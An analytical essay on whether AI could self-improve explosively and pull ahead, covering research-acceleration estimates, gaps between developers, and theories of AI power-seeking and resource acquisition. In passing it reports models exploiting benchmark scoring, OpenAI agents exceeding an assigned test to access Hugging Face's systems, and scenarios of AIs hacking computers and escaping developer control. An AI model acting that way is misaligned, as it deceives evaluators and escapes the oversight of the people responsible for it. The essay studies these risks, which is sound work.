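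Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast AI has been getting cheaper at a fixed level of performance. The pooled growth rate is 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. Research staff at the leading laboratories have grown by 0.86 a year in the same units, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's *time horizons*. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to extra compute. Based on the spread of task lengths in METR's set, each doubling automates about 60 per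 cent of the work that previously only people could do. Combined with the growth in staff, these numbers give capability returns of 3.45.

Both results are above 1, but the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Only efficiency fell short in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent.

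Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. The better-supported result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which was true in 80 per cent of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

The four existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by more than a factor of ten. The highest, based on the falling price of running open models, would by itself give efficiency returns of about 1.4. The lowest, which counts only the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that doesn't depend on scale, would give about 0.1. If software stops improving much once the supply of chips is fixed, then no explosion occurs in this model, however capable AI becomes.

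The model also includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute for experiments, so 49 per cent is too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck. Two other assumptions could each make the result too low. The model never reaches full automation, and it counts an AI with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue only as more efficient.

### What the companies' figures count

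Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. This figure doesn't show who decided what the program should do, or whether the research went faster as a result. The amount of code Anthropic's engineers add each day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but that doesn't show faster research either, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one.

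A more relevant figure from Anthropic is the share of research and development work that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic divided the company's work on its models into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Anthropic's own models rated how far AI had automated the work, so the figure warrants some caution.

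A research task "led by AI" may still involve people. An Anthropic chart that Naam reproduces shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completing none fully autonomously. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore each quote an accurate figure from the same chart.

OpenAI measured how often its models finished real research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes.

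METR's figures are far higher. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to measure the model properly.

Part of the difference from OpenAI's figure comes from the success rate. METR estimated that the best public models of February and March 2026 succeeded 50 per cent of the time on tasks of about 12 hours, but 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about an hour and a half, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An AI that fails half the time can still be useful if somebody checks its work, but it can't carry out a long chain of research by itself. METR also judged that at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks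 longer than eight hours were illegitimate, for example because the model had exploited the scoring.

Even at the same 80 per cent success rate, METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was three hours, twelve times OpenAI's 15 minutes. Naam uses comparisons like this to argue that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. He accepts that the tasks differ. METR's are mostly self-contained problems with a checkable answer, while a task inside a company may depend on months of conversations and half-finished code.

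OpenAI's figure for July was about the same as for the seven months as a whole, although METR's horizons were rising quickly. Researchers may have been handing over harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide real progress. If they weren't, Tadepalli's capability returns are too high. With the other inputs unchanged, those returns stay above 1 only if the horizon on real research tasks doubles at least every 15 months.

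### METR's investigation of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most direct evidence so far. Its staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including test results for unreleased models, and had interviewed employees.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall estimate is that the pace doubled, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

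METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of that number. If so, AI alone multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate, that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and were estimating their own productivity rather than the company's. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

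The estimate of 1.9 could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate improvement on other tasks, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR learned that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

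Outsiders can't check most of this and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that this makes METR's work harder to verify. But he said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining what drove the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which is a reasonable concern.

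In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR was criticizing the argument and did not find that the risk was high. It later reviewed Anthropic's August report and said it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

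Some readers took the November findings as a sign that the self-improvement loop was nearly closed. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that the result surprised METR's own team, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

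But, as in Burtsev's model, fast progress need not be self-sustaining. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, even if that growth didn't cause the change, and the threshold concerns what would happen if compute stopped growing. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. The forecast also covers a year in which Anthropic will presumably keep adding chips, so it doesn't settle the dispute over experiments on a fixed stock of chips.

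### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Cunningham and colleagues turn the threshold into a number that a company could check. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research effort, which they set at 1 because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point
- the number of ECI points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5 from the effect of training compute.

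Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires one more ECI point to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

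On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, 9 per cent a point puts the loop at about 0.6. Naam estimates that the loop must become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts it between 0.1 and 0.2.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Their formula puts the loop between 0.1 and 0.2 if those 16 points made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, which is quite believable. METR's *Featured Research* describes an early 2026 survey in which 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR thinks even this may be too high. The 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's Anthropic estimates is also much closer to Naam's range than to a factor of four, although it concerns newer models and measures the pace of progress rather than research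 effort.

So Naam may be about right, or only somewhat too pessimistic, about the average strength of the loop up to mid-2026. His figure is a much worse guide to what happens next, because the average includes early models that hardly helped, and AI's contribution has grown quickly since. Cunningham and colleagues expect each ECI point to add more than the last, and think their result doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

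Naam also doubts that fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, but the other calculations support him less on this. Tadepalli's central result is 1.07, and Chan and colleagues use estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. None of these would need to be five times larger for the loop to run away. Tadepalli's model gives a figure as low as Naam's only if it uses the slowest estimate of efficiency progress by itself. There is a reasonable case for using that estimate, but it depends on the need for ever more chips, not on how often AI agents get stuck today. If AI learned to do all the research, and experiments could stay small, the loop could pass the threshold without any improvement in the underlying returns.

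### What would show that AI had crossed the threshold

The table compares the latest figures with what we would expect past the threshold. Autonomous work alone doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed, because a fully automated laboratory could still face diminishing returns.

| Measurement | Latest figure | Evidence of a self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity per ECI point | About 9 per cent, probably an overestimate | 15 per cent or more, measured by experiment |
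| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52 | Clearly above 1, with AI labour included in the effort |
| Pace of capability progress at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate, with compute still growing | A pace that keeps rising while chips and staff stay constant |
| Length of real research tasks that AI does alone | About 15 minutes at 80 per cent success at OpenAI | Steady doubling, at least every 15 months |
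| Size of experiment needed to test an idea | Unknown | Small runs that reliably predict the results of the largest |

The second row's condition about AI labour is easy to overlook. Tadepalli measures research effort by counting staff, which was reasonable when AI did little of the work. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose research effort, including AI, now grows fivefold a year, while efficiency still grows about 2.5-fold. The true return would be about 0.57, but counting only human researchers would still give 1.07. Faster efficiency growth would raise the return again, so companies need to publish both growth rates.

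They could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on agents. Like Ho and Whitfill, they want randomised experiments, and they suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents to cut the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, adding millions of automated researchers without more chips would probably achieve little more.

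## Check whether one project could outrun everyone else

Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, but this matters for locality only if its rivals aren't also speeding up. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had to argue about locality from economics and evolution, but now a dozen companies build similar models and outsiders measure the gaps between them.

### Hanson's case from economic history

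In Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2011 debate, Hanson began with the three events he thinks sped up growth the most: whatever first set humans apart (perhaps language), farming, and industry. By his account, each made growth a hundred or more times faster, but the first movers gained much more from some than from others. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking new land and half through locals who copied them and interbred with them. Edinburgh, an early centre of the Industrial Revolution, gained some advantage but didn't take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, though its regions needed one another and a large economy around them.

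Hanson thinks first movers gained less over time because copying and trade became easier. Chimpanzees couldn't learn language from people or sell them anything useful, while a farmer's neighbours could plant the same crops. He expects AI to be at least as easy to copy as industry was. Three cases are very few, but they show that growth can jump hugely without nearly everything going to the place where the jump began.

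The other half of his case rests on research he cites, which finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, as when locomotives slowly became faster and used less fuel. This favours large communities. A programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, because more people find its faults. A team with thirty improvements that its rivals lack is probably missing thirty of theirs, so its overall lead is small. A team can get far ahead of the rest only if one of its ideas is worth more than all the others put together.

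In 2014 Hanson applied this to a project with a tiny share of the world's resources. He thought a system that innovates well across many fields would need thousands of good software modules, and that the project would have to improve most of them faster than everyone else combined. Self-improvement wouldn't help much if the same feedback worked nearly as well on other people's software. Secrecy would stop rivals from building on the project's work, but the project would also lose the income from selling it. Hanson compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, then imagining a blacksmith forging an industry alone.

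Hanson did allow for one exception, brain emulation. An emulation is useless until it is correct, and then it can do whatever the person could. If computing were already cheap when one team got the last part right, that team could suddenly run a great many copies. So Hanson accepts that a sharp threshold could give one project a large lead, but he doesn't expect to find one in ordinary AI software.

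### Yudkowsky's species comparison

Yudkowsky thought AI projects in 2011 looked nothing like an economy. They mostly wrote their own code and used little that other projects' systems had learned. He compared them to species, which share genes among their own members but not with other species.

He had explained the reason in 2008. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it. Even if they run the same source code, they would need a special language to share what they had learned, and AIs with different designs would find it harder still. An AI can also change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different design. Improvements would therefore stay inside the system that made them and build on one another there.

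Yudkowsky expected one project to cross a threshold like the one crossed in the rise of human intelligence, while its rivals still depended on human brains. Chimpanzees have brains similar to ours, but they don't outdo people in any branch of science. He argued that nine tenths of a human brain doesn't produce nine tenths of a scientist, just as dialling nine tenths of his phone number correctly doesn't reach nine tenths of him.

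Hanson replied, much as Cannell later did, that humans got ahead through culture, and added that chimpanzees couldn't copy enough of it to benefit. Better brains and culture could both have mattered, but either way chimpanzees fell behind because they could neither copy humans nor trade with them. The comparison applies to AI only if rival projects can neither copy the leading project nor trade with it.

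### What AI companies share

AI companies can use much of one another's work. Nearly all the leading ones build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many also release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with enough chips, run or modify. In 2008 Yudkowsky observed that nobody could buy ready-made "cognitive content" for a new AI. Open-weight models now provide this, often for free. Developers can also train one model on another's written answers. Because both models use human language, this largely avoids the problem that they may represent a concept such as "apple" differently internally.

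Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as evidence that one laboratory could pull far ahead with a fairly simple system. But few companies were competing to build the best Go program, so a sudden lead there is weaker evidence about a market where several firms spend heavily on the same goal.

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about secrecy. In 2011 Hanson said that trade secrets leak in every industry, and Yudkowsky answered that the National Security Agency keeps its own. AI companies now keep much of their research secret. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, while improvements shared by the whole field made training only 7.5 times as efficient over the period studied. The 61-fold difference suggests that know-how spreads more slowly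 than people often assume, though it is an extreme and doesn't mean that the leader is 61 times as efficient as the runner-up.

The same study is evidence against the "brain in a basement" scenario, in which a small team gets ahead with a brilliant secret method. Training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold and accounted for most of the progress there, so such a team would still need an enormous number of chips to stay ahead.

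### How far apart the developers are

The table uses scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, on the same capabilities index that METR used in its investigation of Anthropic. Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so we can roughly convert a difference in points into months.

| Company and model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
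| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – | – |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

The first four companies are American and within four months of one another. The other three are Chinese and between six and a half and just over eight months behind the leader. Every model's uncertainty interval overlaps with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, so the exact order could be wrong.

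Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend a lot on the method, even for the same models. Epoch AI measured how long ago the best closed model was no better than the current best open one, allowing for statistical error, and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months at a rate of 14 points a year.

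Other measurements mostly fall in this range. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in the same field, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

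A follower can also be a few months behind the leader and still score much lower. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scores 51 on a different index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But by then another closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. Knowing how long ago the leader passed a given level doesn't tell us how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

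It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that it had narrowed since January 2025 and put it at less than a year. Epoch AI's average rose from three months (for 2023 to October 2025) to four months (in early 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the open models have.

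These figures probably understate the lead of the closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The leading closed companies also hold back some of their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The withheld models are the more serious problem for judging foom, since a runaway would start inside a company, with models that outsiders can't score.

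Why developers have stayed close together also matters. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers improve most in the skills where they were behind. The analysis found no sign that a stronger rival predicts a stronger new model once the developer's previous model is taken into account, which is some evidence against copying as the explanation. Another possible explanation is diminishing returns, because a weak model has more easy improvements left. If diminishing returns keep companies level, the companies may not stay level once AI does the research, because an explosion requires returns above the threshold.

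### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both are improving at today's pace. That lead is about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index. If AI research then speeds up tenfold, the leader makes as much progress in three months as it would in 30 at today's pace. A rival that follows the same path three months later is still three months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large.

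At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of today's progress, or about 35 points on the index. GPT-4, as OpenAI released it in March 2023, is 33 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, so the lead would be like one company having GPT-5.5 Pro while its closest competitor had only GPT-4.

The next table shows how much the leader's gap depends on the rival. The leader starts three months ahead and immediately begins to improve at ten times today's pace. Gaps are measured in months of progress at today's pace.

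| What the rival does | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's pace | 30 | 57 |
| Speeds up tenfold, three months after the leader | 30 | 30 |
| Speeds up fivefold at the same time | 18 | 33 |
| Speeds up tenfold at the same time | 3 | 3 |

The 30-month figure is based on a sudden jump to the higher pace. If research instead accelerates along the curve that Chan and colleagues calculated, the leader would make about 18 months of progress, at today's pace, in the last three months before reaching a tenfold pace. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes more generally that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

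*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same effect for two rival countries. The leading country takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates, and the leader covers the second half of this range of capability in about three months. A rival three months behind would be only about halfway when the leader finished. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates for real countries.

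### What shrinks a lead and what widens it

Copying shrinks a lead, but it works less well against a leader that is speeding up. In Gan's model, knowledge spreading from the leader closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. If a follower relied entirely on this, the gap would settle at about ten months of the leader's progress, where the follower gains as much each month as the leader adds. If the leader became ten times as fast, the gap would eventually settle at about 100 months of progress at today's speed. But followers also do their own research, and AI might help them copy faster.

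Theft can erase a lead overnight, because a thief who copies a model's parameters gets the finished model without doing the research. Running it at scale still takes a lot of chips, though, and the copy goes out of date quickly. If progress is ten times as fast as today, a one-month-old copy is behind by what would now take ten months to develop.

Employees take secrets with them when they change jobs. Hanson pointed out that software companies in Silicon Valley accept such leaks because they benefit from other companies' leaks. These leaks depend on employees understanding the methods they take with them. When AI does most of the research, employees may understand less of it, and what they know may be out of date if they take a month to change jobs.

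A lead shrinks most when rivals accelerate too, as the last row of the table shows. A leader that sells its best model speeds rivals up, because they can use the model in their own research. Keeping the model for internal use widens the lead but gives up the revenue that Hanson thought a project would need. Even a temporary delay can keep rivals well behind. If the leader progresses at ten times today's pace and releases each model three months late, everyone else is always working with tools that are 30 months of today's progress behind its own.

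Secret data and methods can also widen a lead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that they could slow followers substantially, but that followers will probably catch up in the long run as long as some progress is still shared. That could be too late if the important events happen in the first six months.

### One system, one company or one country

The evidence is weakest for the claim that a single system could start small and outrun the world. Yudkowsky's species comparison would support this claim if rival AIs couldn't learn from one another, but developers have found several ways to pass on what their models learn. The amount of compute needed at the frontier also counts against it. Hanson has been right about this so far, but all the measurements were made before AI did most of its own research, so they can't rule out a threshold like the one he accepted for brain emulations.

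A runaway by one large company is more plausible. Yudkowsky's point about secrecy supports it, and so does the arithmetic, because a company that is three months ahead could briefly be years ahead in capability. But three other companies were within four months of the leader in May 2026. They would probably reach the same acceleration a few months later, unless the leader found something they couldn't reproduce, or stopped them from using it. So if one company did pull ahead, its lead would most likely be large but temporary.

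A lead in capability doesn't automatically drive rivals out. Yudkowsky mentioned an analysis by Carl Shulman suggesting that if one firm's brain emulations ran 10 per cent faster than the rest, everyone would buy from that firm. But Yudkowsky conceded that real markets are less efficient, and recalled a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the least efficient took ten years to close.

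Leads between countries are longer. The best Chinese model in the table is 6.6 months behind the leader, nearly three times as far behind as Google's. If progress were ten times faster, a 6.6-month lead would equal five and a half years of progress at today's pace. Hanson's history fits countries fairly well, since northern Europe gained far more from industry than Edinburgh did. The companies in a leading country share a labour market and could speed up together.

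National leads can shrink quickly, though. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular leaderboard fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The MMLU result somewhat overstates the convergence, because the best models were already close to the maximum score.

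On present evidence, a few companies in one country are more likely to pull ahead of everyone else than one company is to pull ahead of the other few. This would not be a local foom in the 2008 sense, but it could become one if the leading company turned a lead of a few months into an advantage its rivals couldn't copy, such as control of most of the world's chips.

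## Check whether it could acquire the resources it needs

A lead of a few months could become permanent if the leader used the time to gain chips, money or factories that its rivals couldn't match. This would depend on whether the AI or its owner would seek more resources, whether they could get them, and how much they would need.

AI companies already want more chips and revenue, so if they stay in control of a capable AI, they would almost certainly use it to get both, even if the AI had no goals of its own. People mainly disagree about whether an AI would gather resources against its owner's wishes.

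### Why an AI might want more

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Nobody would have to program an AI to seek resources, because more computing power, money or energy will usually help with whatever it is trying to do. An AI that wants to cure a disease can run more experiments, and one that wants to make paperclips can buy more wire.

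Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. In 2012 Bostrom wrote that some things improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to state the idea mathematically. They model a world with a finite number of states, where an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. The agent's *power* in a state is roughly the best reward it could get from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each state).

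In one of their examples, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutting down brings an average reward of 1/2 per step. In the room, the agent gets the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With *n* such states to choose from, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the agent has more power when it has more options.

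The main results don't depend on random rewards. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. Whenever one arrangement makes shutting down the best choice, swapping two rewards produces an arrangement that favours the room, so at least as many arrangements favour the room as favour shutting down. In this sense, most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown and keep its options open.

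This does not show that AI would seize resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorems apply to agents that always choose perfectly, which no trained AI does. The theorems also give every arrangement of rewards equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good ones.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a stronger result might not be enough. Showing that power is useful for many goals doesn't show that many agents would pursue it, much less that they would pursue so much of it that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could likewise value resources without being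 willing to do whatever it takes to get them.

Thorstad also argues that the counting argument can be used to predict harmless behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states, three states lie outside it, and each of the hundred is equally likely to carry the highest reward. Then 97 per cent of agents should enter Dreamland and stay there. If real agents would do this, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If clever agents would stay out because they see that the 97 states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

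This is a serious problem for the theorems as forecasts. It weakens Omohundro's informal argument less, because money and chips help an agent get more of what it already wants, besides giving it more states to choose from.

Another part of Thorstad's case is weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a model's answer in a conversation is poor evidence of what an agent will do halfway through a long task, particularly if the action in question is much less extreme, such as using a computer it wasn't given.

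Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models agents with randomly generated final goals and finds that power is useful for most of them. But without knowing an agent's goals, it is often impossible to say which of two options gives it more power. A chip factory and a television network, for example, give power over different things. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it likes best.

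If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what an already very powerful AI would do than what a weaker system would do while gaining power.

### Lawful and unlawful ways to get them

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an AI that starts with little hardware and needs to find more. It runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. If it took over poorly defended computers and gained 10,000 times as much computing power, those changes would take five years, even if it improved only ten times as fast. Every later improvement would also run on the extra hardware, so the AI's progress might become self-sustaining.

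A *resource overhang* is a supply of resources ready for anyone who works out how to use them. Yudkowsky's own terms were "resource bonanza", for a sudden gain in resources, and "hardware overhang", for computers that were already very fast but that nobody knew how to use for thinking. Processors then ran through about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so Yudkowsky thought that getting AI right could bring a sudden jump in the speed of thought.

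Yudkowsky also considered legal ways for an AI to acquire resources. It could rent a bigger cloud, or find a product with practically unlimited demand and need only half of its rented computing power to pay the bills. According to a summary of Carl Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a guest post in the 2008 debate, a project staffed by fast software copies of its engineers could also devise many new ways to raise capital.

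Demand is never unlimited, because prices fall as a company sells more. But the lawful routes have been very productive. Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are investing more capital, relative to the size of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Investors provided much of this capital before AI could do a researcher's job. Owners also give their AI systems more compute when that is profitable, as OpenAI did with AI coding in 2026.

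An AI might also acquire computing resources unlawfully. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so AI can already reach computers that nobody has authorised it to use. Keeping control of a computer is much harder than gaining brief access to it, though. Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might be able to keep running outside their developers' computers, in networks that would be hard to shut down.

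Hacking looks like a less important way to get a large amount of compute than it did in 2008. A project with a thousand processors could grow 10,000-fold by taking over other people's computers, but a leading developer could not, because 10,000 times its present computing power is almost certainly more than exists. Stolen computers would be most useful to an AI that wanted to escape its owner's control, even if that left it with much less hardware.

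The two routes also fail in different ways. An AI that gets its chips from its owner can lose them whenever the owner changes its mind, so it has to keep the owner satisfied. An AI that steals them has to stay hidden or defend them. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson suggested that the first competitor to grab a resource gains a further advantage if the resource is worth much more than the effort of seizing and defending it. Yudkowsky added that an AI that had taken over the internet's badly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs. Holding power stations and chip factories would be harder, because they need staff, fuel and spare parts that people can refuse to supply.

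### What a developer already has

In 2008, the assumed starting point was a small team in a basement, which would have had to acquire hardware. A large developer today already has enough hardware for about 20 million automated researchers, by Chan and colleagues' estimate, and needs only the software.

Hanson once put the gap between one person and all of humanity at ten orders of magnitude. Twenty million researchers would cover a little over seven of those before any takeoff. Chan and colleagues also expect that, after full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would make the automated workforce 100 times as large within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that much. Even if the company bought few extra chips, its workforce would grow from 20 million to 2 billion, a fifth of the 10 billion in Hanson's comparison.

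This comparison favours the AI. Hanson's measure was close to economic output, which includes physical work, and 2 billion researchers in a data centre can't drive a lorry or pour concrete. A company that moved all its chips to research would also lose the customers who help pay for those chips.

The resource claim is already partly true. A leading developer has enough computing power for an enormous research workforce and can raise money on the scale of a national project. This weakens the old objection that a self-improving AI would never find enough hardware. But a developer doesn't have a large share of the world's energy, materials or labour, and the developer, not the AI, controls the chips. For the claim in the 2008 package to come true, the AI or its owner would still have to gain control of a great deal that now belongs to other people.

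How much more it would need depends on its goal. A software-driven intelligence explosion needs no extra chips, by definition. Gaining power over other people might not require a large share of the economy either. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that someone with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Outproducing everyone else would take much more resources, but the amount is easier to calculate.

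### How long it takes to reach half of world output

Suppose a project produces 1 per cent of world output and everyone else produces 99 per cent. For the project to reach half, the ratio of its output to everyone else's has to rise from 1/99 to 1, a 99-fold increase. If the project grows at rate *g* and the rest of the world at rate *h*, both continuously compounded, the time this takes is

*t* = ln(99) / (*g* − *h*)

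where ln(99), the natural logarithm of 99, is about 4.6. Output that doubles every year has a *g* of ln(2), or 0.69. If the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year, the project needs 4.6/(0.69 − 0.03), or about 7 years. If its output doubles every month, *g* is twelve times as large, at 8.3, and the project needs about 7 months.

For any other starting share *s*, (1 − *s*)/*s* replaces 99. The table shows how many months it would take to reach half of world output if everyone else grows by 3 per cent a year.

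| Starting share | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 125 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 per cent | 83 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 10 per cent | 40 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 25 per cent | 20 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

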